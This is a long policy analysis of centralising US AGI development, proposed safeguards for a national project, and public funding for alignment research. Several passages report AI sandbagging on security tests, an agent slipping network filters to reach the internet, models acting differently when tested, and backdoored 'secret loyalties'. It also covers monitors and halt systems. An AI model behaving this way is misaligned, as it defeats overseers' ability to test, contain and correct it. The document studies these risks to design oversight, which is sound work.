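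One project would be easier to stop than several, as Barnett and Scher noted, but one person could also keep it going even if it were unsafe. Regulators could get most of the same benefit with several projects if they had the power to pause every developer at once. Congress has not given them that power, so well-regulated companies, like a well-run national project, remain hypothetical.

A merger would also put all the effort behind one set of managers and technical choices. One reader argued that in nuclear fusion, supporters of one large reactor design won most of the public money for half a century and left better designs unexplored. Another replied that the materials of the time were the real obstacle. Whichever reader is right, if a single AGI project chose a poor alignment method, no comparable laboratory would be trying another.

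### Power concentration and the risk of a coup

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about power concentration. When several companies have similar models, each employs experts who could recognise misconduct at another company, and each has a commercial reason to expose it. After a merger, nearly all the people who could recognise it would work for the same organisation.

Outsiders would also have less access to advanced AI. Companies sell their best models partly because a rival would otherwise take their customers. A project with no rival could sell an older model at a high price and keep the best one for its own research and planning. Newspapers, businesses and opposition parties would then have much weaker AI than the people they were trying to hold to account.

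A single project would probably have closer ties to the president, who has limited time and can follow one organisation more closely than five. Those ties could improve supervision. They would also give the executive more direct use of the technology, and give the project more government resources and less independence.

A merger could also make it easier to hide a secret loyalty, which is an undetected bias in an AI system towards its developers or another small group. The system might give advice that subtly favours the group, or contain a backdoor that makes it obey a hidden command. If the army, the police and the tax office all used systems built on one model with such a backdoor, whoever knew the command could control a large part of the state. A merger would remove the rival developers who would have the skill to find the backdoor. Hadshar and Davidson concede that fierce competition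 could also make a secret loyalty easier to hide, by giving a chief executive an excuse to skip checks.

Aschenbrenner responds that existing institutions already stop the armed forces from seizing power. These institutions work partly because a coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom would refuse. If AI could do their jobs, the plotters would need far fewer people. He also expects companies to develop civilian uses once the danger has passed, much as Boeing used its bomber technology for the 707 airliner. But the people running the project would have a lot of influence over when the danger was judged to have passed.

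Keeping several companies doesn't remove the problem, because one could pull far ahead if its AI automated AI research. Hadshar and Davidson propose outside oversight and a requirement to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as the best. They also suggest making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in method) used for its best model. This would limit its lead, but each sale would create another copy of the weights that spies could steal.

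Better security helps against some abuses. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the standard. Such controls could stop the head of a project from secretly copying or altering a model, but would do little to stop a president from using it openly through people with authorised access.

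### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

They tentatively think centralisation would do more harm than good, because the added concentration of power would outweigh modest safety benefits. They are more confident that the answer is unclear, and they think nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

They list several ways they could be wrong. The government might be able to secure one project but not several, or regulation might fail to slow the companies down. Someone might design a single project with reliable protection against a coup, although they had seen no convincing plan. They might also be underestimating the danger of misaligned AI. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and note that many people's estimates are higher.

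One reader thought the verdict depended entirely on the risk of losing control of the AI, since it matters much less who controls the project if nobody can control the AI. The reply was that a higher estimate of that risk wouldn't settle the question, because a merger might intensify the race with China and some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The reader still has a good point. Suppose that losing control and permanent dictatorship are equally bad, and that a merger would remove a fifth of the risk of losing control but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, the merger lowers it by only two percentage points while adding three points of dictatorship risk, so it does more harm than good. If the risk starts at 40%, the merger lowers it by eight points and is clearly worthwhile.

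Hadshar and Davidson dispute some advocates' claim that a merger is inevitable and that the only useful question is how to design it. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI cost $100 billion and the market were worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market could both make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and the government can get deeply involved through contracts without a merger.

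They think that whether there is one project or several matters less than how well either is run and overseen. A national project could be safer than several reckless companies if it had strong outside checks, but less safe than several well-regulated companies if it were secretive.

### Centralising only the first stage

A compromise would centralise pre-training and leave the rest to companies. Hadshar and Davidson mention this design, and a comment on the Forethought analysis describes it in more detail. One project would pre-train each new model and test it for catastrophic dangers. The law would ban the project from all other activities, so it could not earn monopoly profits or spend them on lobbying. More than five companies would then adapt the model, build products on it and sell access, so customers who disliked one company's terms could go to another.

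This would stop American companies from racing to pre-train ever larger models while still letting them compete for customers. But developers now also spend heavily on later training, and the large run that OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning. Companies could move their race to that stage. To prevent this, a law would need to limit the total compute used on each model, including any that companies add later.

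Access also conflicts with security. If the companies receive the weights, there are at least six places to attack. If the companies instead work through the project's own computers, the project can cut off a company that criticises it. The project would also keep some powerful systems for itself, since the proposal lets it train AI agents for its own research. The comment acknowledges that someone still needs to work out whether limits on such a project would hold.

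For a single project, the government would have to stop everyone else from pre-training large models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government might do this without an explicit ban, by using the Defense Production Act to take most of the necessary computing resources. The legal basis for using the Act this way is disputed, so a bill should include the ban and define which training runs it covers.

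Other proposals share some of these features but have different aims. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that a group of smaller countries pool their pre-training to catch up with the frontier, which would add a developer instead of merging existing ones. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes opening one or more AGI companies to investors worldwide, under rules set by a government. That would spread the profits more widely, but the host government and the companies' managers could still hold most of the power.

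### Conditions that favour each choice

The table lists the estimates the choice mainly depends on. Readers can enter their own figures in the last column. Multiplying the first two rows gives the reduction in risk from a merger, which has to be weighed against the rise in the third row.

| Estimate | One project looks better if | Several look better if | Your figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control of AI if several companies continue | It is high | It is low | …% |
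| Share of that risk a merger would remove | It is large, because the companies would keep racing | It is small, because rules or caution would slow them anyway | …% |
| Rise in the chance of a permanent dictatorship after a merger | It is small, because outside checks would survive a hostile president | It is large, because the checks depend on the people they restrain | …points |
| Chance that Congress passes and enforces strong rules for several developers | It is low | It is high | …% |
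| Chance that a state steals weights from one project, and from at least one of several | The first figure is much lower | The figures are similar, because the government protects every developer | …% and …% |
| Chance that safe AI systems could contain a dangerous one | It is low, so one failure is enough for catastrophe | It is high, so more attempts at alignment help | …% |
| Change in the lead over China after China responds | The lead grows, and leaders would use it for safety | The lead shrinks | …months |

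## Writing safeguards into the project's rules

If a government goes ahead with an AGI project, the project's founding law should establish who can stop the work and what has to happen before it restarts. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse sets out a detailed design for this in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, published in September 2025. She takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but assumes it has one under direct government control and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous.

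Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. She doesn't say how many experts she interviewed or where they disagreed. *Big Picture AI Safety*, another interview study, used 17 interviews. Interviews are good for collecting ideas and finding flaws in them, but hers can't show that most experts support the design or that it would work. Industries that already use similar rules provide better evidence.

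### The seven features

| Feature | Who acts | Trigger | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams | Every quarter, a set increase in compute, or a listed dangerous ability | Alert the board, the auditors and the White House |
| Pauses | Any member of staff, or the president | Suspicion of an extreme and imminent risk | Halt a training run at once |
| Board | Civilian technical experts | A larger training run, a new use of a model, or a restart | Approve or forbid it |
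| Audit and risk monitoring | Two separate teams | Continuous audit; a risk estimate at each checkpoint | Inspect and estimate, but not stop work |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the development teams | A rival's progress or an international crisis | Advise and prepare diplomacy |
| Verification research | A national laboratory | Starts with the project | Build tools for checking a treaty |
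| Limits on automated research | Safety teams draft, the board approves | Models begin to speed up AI research | Cap the speed-up and the AI's authority |

How often teams report depends on how large an increase in compute triggers a report. In 2025 OpenAI's policy required new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Google DeepMind's used a factor of six. Over a hundredfold increase, the first rule would produce six reports and the second two. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the abilities that trigger a report to fall well short of those that trigger a pause, so that the board gets some warning.

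Urgent findings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American officials use to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. Less urgent disagreements would follow a process borrowed from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Objectors could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. The law would also have to protect whistleblowers better. It now protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. One remedy is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

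Any employee could pause a training run by telling a duty officer, who would have to carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and keep away from the model during that time, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Because a spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse this power, a pause of more than an hour would need approval from someone more senior. The president could also halt any run, but only through the same officer, since the data centre would have no outside connection.

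The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints before and after pre-training, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's. She therefore expects pauses, and a sponsor should tell Congress that the project might stop for months.

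The board would judge the safety cases. Her closest model for its membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but Congress would make the AGI board's decisions binding. Reversible decisions would need a simple majority, and restarting after a pause would need a supermajority. She doesn't define the supermajority. If it were two thirds of five members, a restart would need four votes, so one party could not approve it alone. The law should set the threshold as a share of all five seats, including empty ones. Otherwise a president could leave two seats empty, and two of the three remaining members could approve a restart.

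The auditors would check that staff follow the rules and would try to break the project's alignment methods. A special inspector general could lead them, like the one for Afghan reconstruction. They would have far more access than the outside auditors promised in the White House Accord. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, because people deciding whether to take a risk may bias their estimates of it. Nuclear engineers aim for less than one major core meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, but AI researchers have no agreed target and no established way to calculate the risk.

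The geopolitics division would track China's progress separately from the teams that build the models, because those teams could exaggerate it to justify working faster. Earlier rivals have been misjudged in this way. The division would also write detailed plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, stolen weights and a coup from inside the project.

Verification research would make a treaty more practical. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, but computing leaves no physical trace that separates a permitted training run from a banned one. Researchers could instead build controls into chips, such as one that stops a chip from working without a valid licence. This work is less secret than the models, so other countries could help. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on verification in 1988, when they tested methods for measuring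 each other's nuclear explosions.

The final feature limits how much AI may speed up the project's own research. If models made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours a week on review. The board would set a maximum speed-up and decide which tasks people may not hand over to AI.

### From a test result to a decision

Suppose an engineer is testing a half-trained model's computer security skills one night. The model does well in exercises labelled as practice, but poorly when the instructions say a high score will lead to tighter restrictions. It may be underperforming on purpose. She calls the duty officer, who stops the run.

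By three o'clock she has sent a short justification to the auditors and the risk team. They repeat the test, get the same result and judge it credible. By eight the board and a designated White House official know about it. The technical team spends the next two weeks preparing a safety case, in which they argue that the model was reacting to odd wording. The risk team thinks this is the most likely explanation, but puts the chance of losing control if training continues at 1%, above the board's limit of 0.1%. Three board members vote to restart and two vote against, so the run stays stopped.

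Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the geopolitics division would then turn to its plan for an American pause. The United States would tell China that it had paused, show evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a treaty.

The scenario also shows that the design doesn't settle whether training could resume if the senior managers were asleep at three o'clock. A pause of more than an hour needs their approval, so training might resume without it, but a restart needs a supermajority of the board. The founding law should keep the run stopped until someone with authority approves a restart.

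### The atmosphere calculation and Challenger

In July 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that reaction sustained itself, it could burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found the idea implausible, and further calculations indicated that hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The best-known written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the first test. The three physicists still wanted more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

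The physicists took the danger seriously and got the right answer, but the people who judged the risk also worked on the bomb, and nobody independent could check them. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, gave a limit of about three chances in a million in an interview published in 1959, long after the test. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would have required a limit and a written case before the explosion. Independent judges would have been hard to find, as they would be for AGI, because the project would hire many of the people qualified to sit on its board. She suggests looking for them in government testing bodies and independent research groups such as METR.

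The Challenger disaster supports her design more strongly. On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold could stop the rubber seals from working. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately and withdrew the advice, after one told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. The officials with the final say never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

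The engineers' evidence was incomplete. The coldest flight had the worst seal damage, but a warm flight had some too. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later said that the managers had wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. Under the rules proposed for an AGI project, an engineer could have stopped the countdown directly, and the dispute would have reached the board. But NASA had already placed a formal launch constraint on the seals after earlier damage, and a manager waived it for flight after flight. A founding law therefore also has to specify who may grant exceptions and require them to report each one to the board.

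### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI has since tried several of these safeguards. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its monitoring system should also raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to show that the most serious alerts are false or pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, which a national project would need to include in its budget.

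The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring system did raise an alert within 15 minutes, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported. OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused other work on its most capable models until 1 October.

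The safety case did not prevent the breach, but it listed the assumptions, so engineers could see which one had failed. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

In November OpenAI introduced a central halt system. Its *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research job in which a model produces output and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop too. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an alert that had not led to the expected stop. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and under the August rules the alert and the decision could take an hour. OpenAI has partly addressed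 this delay. Training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A national project could copy this technology almost unchanged.

A national project could not copy the authority behind OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's managers decide when to pause, what counts as safe and when to restart, and no outside board can overrule them. Voluntary limits in a company policy are also easy to remove, while a statute is harder to change. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February.

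### Whether the project would use its brakes

The hardest objection to answer is that a project founded to beat China may ignore its own safeguards, and that secrecy would hide this from the public. A single project would have no American rivals, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if tests were inconclusive, it might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that a foreign project would overtake it.

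A president might oppose a decision to stop. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A president with that view would choose the board's members and might dismiss those who voted to stop. In June 2025 Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without cause according to Hanson. Congress could give board members fixed terms and protection from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections in recent years.

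Control over money may be more reliable. Congress could release funds for each larger training run only after the board approved it, so that officials who ignored a vote would also be spending money illegally. The law could require the project to tell the congressional intelligence committees, including members of the minority party, about every pause, exception and overruled objection within two days. Public reporting could follow the model of the Defense Department inspector general's semiannual reports, which come out within 60 days with secret material removed. A public summary of an AGI project could give the number of pauses and votes without describing the models.

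Progress on verification would make it easier to stop, since leaders would have less reason to fear that China was continuing in secret. The law could not bind a president and a congressional majority who both wanted to continue, but they would have to change it openly or break it, and either way more people would know.

Some signs of failure would be visible from outside, such as empty board seats, late public reports and several safety staff resigning at once. The intelligence committees could look for others. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and the committees should be suspicious if a project with thousands of staff goes a year without a pause. They should also ask for an explanation if risk estimates always fall just below the limit, or if managers raise a limit a week before a model is due to cross it. The simplest test would be an unannounced drill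 in which a junior engineer asks for a halt at three in the morning and an inspector times how long the chips keep running.

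## Funding a large project for AI safety alone

A government that decides against building AGI could still pay for a large programme of safety research. Its scientists might study how to detect a model that deceives its users, or how to keep an AI agent within set limits. Developers could then use the findings, and the government would have no AGI of its own to protect or misuse.

### The proposals since 2023

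Samuel Hammond followed his Politico essay with a fuller plan, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). The project would bring the heads of the leading developers together to disclose their plans in confidence, and speed up the construction of government data centres with no outside connection. It would compel the companies to cooperate on alignment and to train risky models in those centres. It would also give outside scientists facilities for studying the insides of large models, and give federal agencies a cloud service for training their own models.

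Hammond sorts research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could freely build products on existing models (green). To train a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep the weights private (orange). The largest training runs could take place only in the government's centres (red).

This plan would still involve the government in AGI development. Hammond wants it to train models far more powerful than companies can profitably build, so that researchers see dangerous behaviour years before it reaches the market. He accepts that this might produce superintelligence early, and would rather find out under controlled conditions. He expected "several billion dollars" to be enough, and estimated at the time that GPT-4 had cost no more than $200 million to train. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together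 now invest about $2 billion a day, so the same sum would no longer put a government ahead.

Others also invoked the Manhattan Project. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" to work out how to build safe AI. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, called for a Manhattan Project for alignment in *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the time Trump returned to office. He wanted to pursue many unconventional approaches at once, much as Groves paid for several ways of making bomb material.

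Later proposals are smaller and more detailed. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into "CAISI+".

| Proposal | Goal | Budget | Host | Access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's project | Alignment research, and models beyond the commercial frontier | Several billion dollars | Energy Department or another civilian agency, such as NIST | Compulsory cooperation by companies |
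| Rosenblatt's project | Many unconventional approaches to alignment | None given | None named | Not addressed |
| CAISI+ | Model testing, emergency warnings and safety research | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | Commerce Department | Weights held in a secure government facility |

CAISI+ would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips for its most sensitive tests, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Protecting the chips is harder than buying them, because the facility would have to meet SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale. Without that level of security, the centre could not safely hold the model weights that some tests require.

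In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended at least $84 million a year for CAISI, along with research on verifying international agreements. Like CAISI+, this proposal is closer to a well-funded testing agency than to a megaproject. Of these plans, only Hammond's has both a large budget and a named host, and it is also the most likely to turn into an AGI project.

### What governments have funded

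The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. New partners raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, so about a fifth of the money comes from a frontier developer whose models the funded researchers may criticise. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, researchers at 466 institutions sent more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

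One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. Another team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

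It is too early to judge the research, as most of the grants are no more than a year old. The UK AI Security Institute initially promised another round for summer 2026, but its publication *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a longer record. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program or control system will always stay within stated limits. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing such proofs, AI systems trained to use the tools, and trials in areas such as power grids and supply chains.

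ARIA abandoned much of that plan. In 2025 it cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part, for which DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that companies would soon supply many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of trials, and in May 2026 it published a new plan focused on the tools and cybersecurity.

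ARIA was probably right to stop, and it decided quickly, whereas the US government kept funding the Clinch River reactor for eight years after the project had stopped making sense. But the £18 million was nearly a third of the budget, and the case for spending it disappeared before ARIA had chosen a team.

In June 2026 two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, announced AI Forge, a research programme run with CAISI. University teams will work on interpretability (explaining why a model acts as it does), control, and resistance to attack. The agencies promise these teams access to frontier-scale compute and models, which few academics have. DARPA's *AI Forge* page mentions nearly 130 responses to a request for information, but no total budget or awards. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million per project and counts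 15 research challenges. One project for each challenge would cost between $11 million and $45 million in total.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. A safety project housed there might have trouble publishing unfavorable findings.

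The two British programmes, a year of funding for CAISI and the highest figure for AI Forge come to about $170 million, most of it spread over several years. No reliable total exists for what companies spend on developing frontier models, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest that much every two hours. Much of their spending is for serving customers, but even if only 1% went to developing frontier models, they would spend more than 40 times the public total on them in a year. This comparison leaves out the safety research that developers fund.

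### Whether more money would help

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's launch statement. The institute's grants partly support him. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's contribution let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted.

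The sums are small, however. The average grant was about £450,000, so the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost about £18 million. Funding all 800 applications would have cost around £360 million, or $480 million. A larger fund would attract more applicants, but anyone who asks Congress for $10 billion needs to explain what they would spend the rest on.

Some of the funding could pay for more parallel work, at least in interpretability. Hammond imagined part of his project as a jobs programme for interpretability researchers, because so much of the work was done by hand. He also described an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older model. The task divides into 307,200 pieces, one for each neuron, but only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for most of what a neuron did. DARPA found with Strategic Computing that dividing a problem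 doesn't help if the separate results can't be combined to solve it.

Other work has to happen in order, so ten times as many researchers would not finish it ten times sooner. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, has researchers first find out which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, then automate the explanations. *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a forum post, lists a longer sequence: connect a system's symbols to the world, teach it human values, then work out how to combine different people's values.

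The project's end point is also hard to define. The UK institute warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so researchers would have to keep repeating their tests. The tests can also give misleading results, because an agent may learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

How much a project needs the strongest models depends on the research. A mathematician can prove a theorem about learning without one, but a team trying to detect sophisticated deception needs a model capable of it, and developers decide who may study their models. For experimental work, an agreement requiring developers to provide access could be worth more than another billion dollars. Academics are also short of compute. Lawfare cites an estimate that private companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, the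 federal programme that gives researchers computing time.

The number of experienced people is probably a tighter limit than money. CAISI+ would employ 80 to 150 technical staff, roughly as many as the UK institute. A project ten times that size would compete with AI developers for the same researchers, and federal pay limits would put it at a disadvantage. Universities could train more people, but a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish after the dates many of the proposals give for AGI's arrival.

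AI systems that do research could ease that shortage. The Institute for Progress reports a test in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the researchers. The test covered a single problem with a numerical score, and two people are a very small comparison group. If the result holds more widely, a government could expand safety research by buying more computing time, which is much easier than hiring more experts.

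People would still have to judge the results. DARPA's guide warns that automated explanations of a model can be "fluent but unfaithful", meaning convincing but wrong. ARIA's approach avoids this for some problems, because a small trusted program checks each proof, and a model can't pass by satisfying only a few test cases. But a proof that a firewall works does not establish that the model that wrote it has acceptable goals. Large sums would therefore probably speed up work that a computer can check, and do less for the rest of alignment.

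### Objections to a safety-only project

Safety research can make AI more capable. Dalrymple expects frontier developers to use ARIA's open-source tools to train better reasoning. One of the UK grants pays for a training method that should make a model's behaviour easier to predict, and its inventors will also test whether it improves performance. Rosenblatt sees this overlap as an advantage, arguing that the best alignment research improves capabilities because it makes systems safer and more reliable. This argument is fair for a method that companies would soon have found anyway, but weaker for Hammond's plan, in which the government deliberately trains the most powerful models in the world. A funder could have outside reviewers compare the likely gains in safety and capability before each large grant, and delay publication if the capability gain is much larger.

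A government could also relabel ordinary AI work as safety research, as the US government seems to have done with existing science funding for the Genesis Mission. AI Forge shows how this might happen. DARPA presents the programme as a way to meet military needs, and one of its interpretability challenges includes advancing AI systems that plan and carry out scientific research, which is capability work by most definitions. Another challenge, however, is to find ways to contain an agent whose goals have diverged from its operator's, a central problem in alignment. Supporters argue in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that alignment research will get into military systems only through such cooperation. Congress could separate the two kinds of work by requiring every grant to name a specific failure that the research would detect or prevent.

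The hardest objection to answer is that the results may come too late. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* argues for strict global limits on AI so that an alignment project could take 30 years instead of five. Hammond thinks AGI is coming whatever governments do, so he would speed up safety research without slowing anything else. ARIA's experience weakens his case, because about a year of progress was enough to overturn its plan.

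In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress suggests that the government could set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research, and that companies crossing one would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or useful applications. This could redirect far more talent and compute than a grant programme, because the companies already have both. Public research would still be useful for working out where to set the thresholds. Hammond expects that his project might produce solid evidence for shutting down AI development.

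### A programme with three milestones

A sponsor could start with a three-year programme and use its results to decide whether to expand it. At the top of the cost range for CAISI+, the programme would cost $275 million to set up and $155 million a year to run, or $740 million over the three years. An Apollo-sized budget would be about a thousand times larger over the same period.

1. **Access, by the end of the first year.** Two frontier developers let three university teams repeat a published safety experiment on the weights of a current model. The teams publish their results without needing the developers' approval. They would work inside the developers' own data centres at first, because construction of the secure facility for CAISI+ would not begin until the second year.

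2. **A blind test, by the end of the second year.** One group prepares 20 versions of a model and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to train it to deceive. A second group, which doesn't know the results, has to classify at least 18 correctly. Someone guessing would manage that about once in 5,000 attempts. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supports a similar contest between teams that hide deception and teams that look for it.

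3. **A test on a stronger model, by the end of the third year.** The second group deposits its tools with an auditor before a developer releases its next major model. The first group then prepares 20 versions of the new model, and the second has to reach 18 again without changing the tools.

The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could check all three tests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the same office for the third-year review in its own proposal. Passing all three would justify a larger budget, although deception engineers plant may be easier to find than deception a model develops on its own. If the tools passed the second test but failed the third, developers would know not to rely on them when deciding whether to release a new model.

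## Funding many smaller programmes instead

A government could also divide its money among many programmes, so that it doesn't depend on one design or one set of managers. It could do this in several ways, which differ mainly in when it pays and what it can still cancel.

### ARPA-style programmes

An ARPA-style agency, named after the body that became DARPA, hires programme managers for fixed terms, usually three to five years. Each manager picks a problem, funds several teams that try different approaches to it, and sets deadlines for showing progress. The manager then drops the weaker teams and gives their money to the others. Because their terms are fixed, few managers build a career on defending one project.

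Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) is running a €125 million AI competition on similar lines. Teams had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as how much data or energy a system needs, according to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026). The rules exclude incremental improvements to existing architectures. Ten teams started in July 2026.

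| Stage | Teams | Money for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, until February 2027 | 10 | Up to €3 million | €30 million |
| Second | Up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Third, until autumn 2028 | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

An equal split would have given each team about €12.5 million, whereas a team that reaches the end gets €26.5 million. But the jury may drop the best team early. If it has an 80% chance of keeping that team at each of the two cuts, the team reaches the final stage 64% of the time. There are no results yet, since the jury makes its first cut in February.

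Fuchs (2019) lists among the ARPA model's problems a tension between autonomy and accountability, as well as high staff turnover. Strategic Computing, for example, lost all three of its founders in one year. She adds that one success can justify many failures, but that nobody can measure one-in-a-thousand ideas quickly enough to inform a vote on funding. It can therefore take years to tell a bold programme from a bad one. Cancellations are easier to check. ARIA dropped part of its safety programme when the reasons for it disappeared, whereas a manager who has never cancelled anything is probably only distributing grants.

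### Focused research organisations

Some useful work is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. A focused research organisation is a full-time team set up to do one such project, often within about five years. For example, since 2023 one has maintained Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check. AI developers use it to check proofs their models write.

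In May 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a government version, called X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years. The teams will work outside traditional institutions and receive money as they reach milestones. The first call covered scientific instruments and quantum systems, so AI is mostly a tool in the programme so far. The programme is too new to have results.

The idea resembles a plan Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress published in 2025. According to AIP, he proposed 25 X-Labs for AI in science, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. That would cost between $1.75 billion and $8.75 billion. NSF's budget for X-Labs averages $150 million a year, enough for three to fifteen laboratories of that size. R&D World noted that the announcement came while the administration was proposing its large cut to NSF's funding. The proposed cut is about thirty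 times the yearly X-Labs budget.

### Prizes and advance purchases

A prize pays only for a result, and anyone who meets the entry rules can compete. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, awarded $29.5 million over two years for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws for the final, and the seven competing systems found 54 and patched 43. The systems also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems for others to use.

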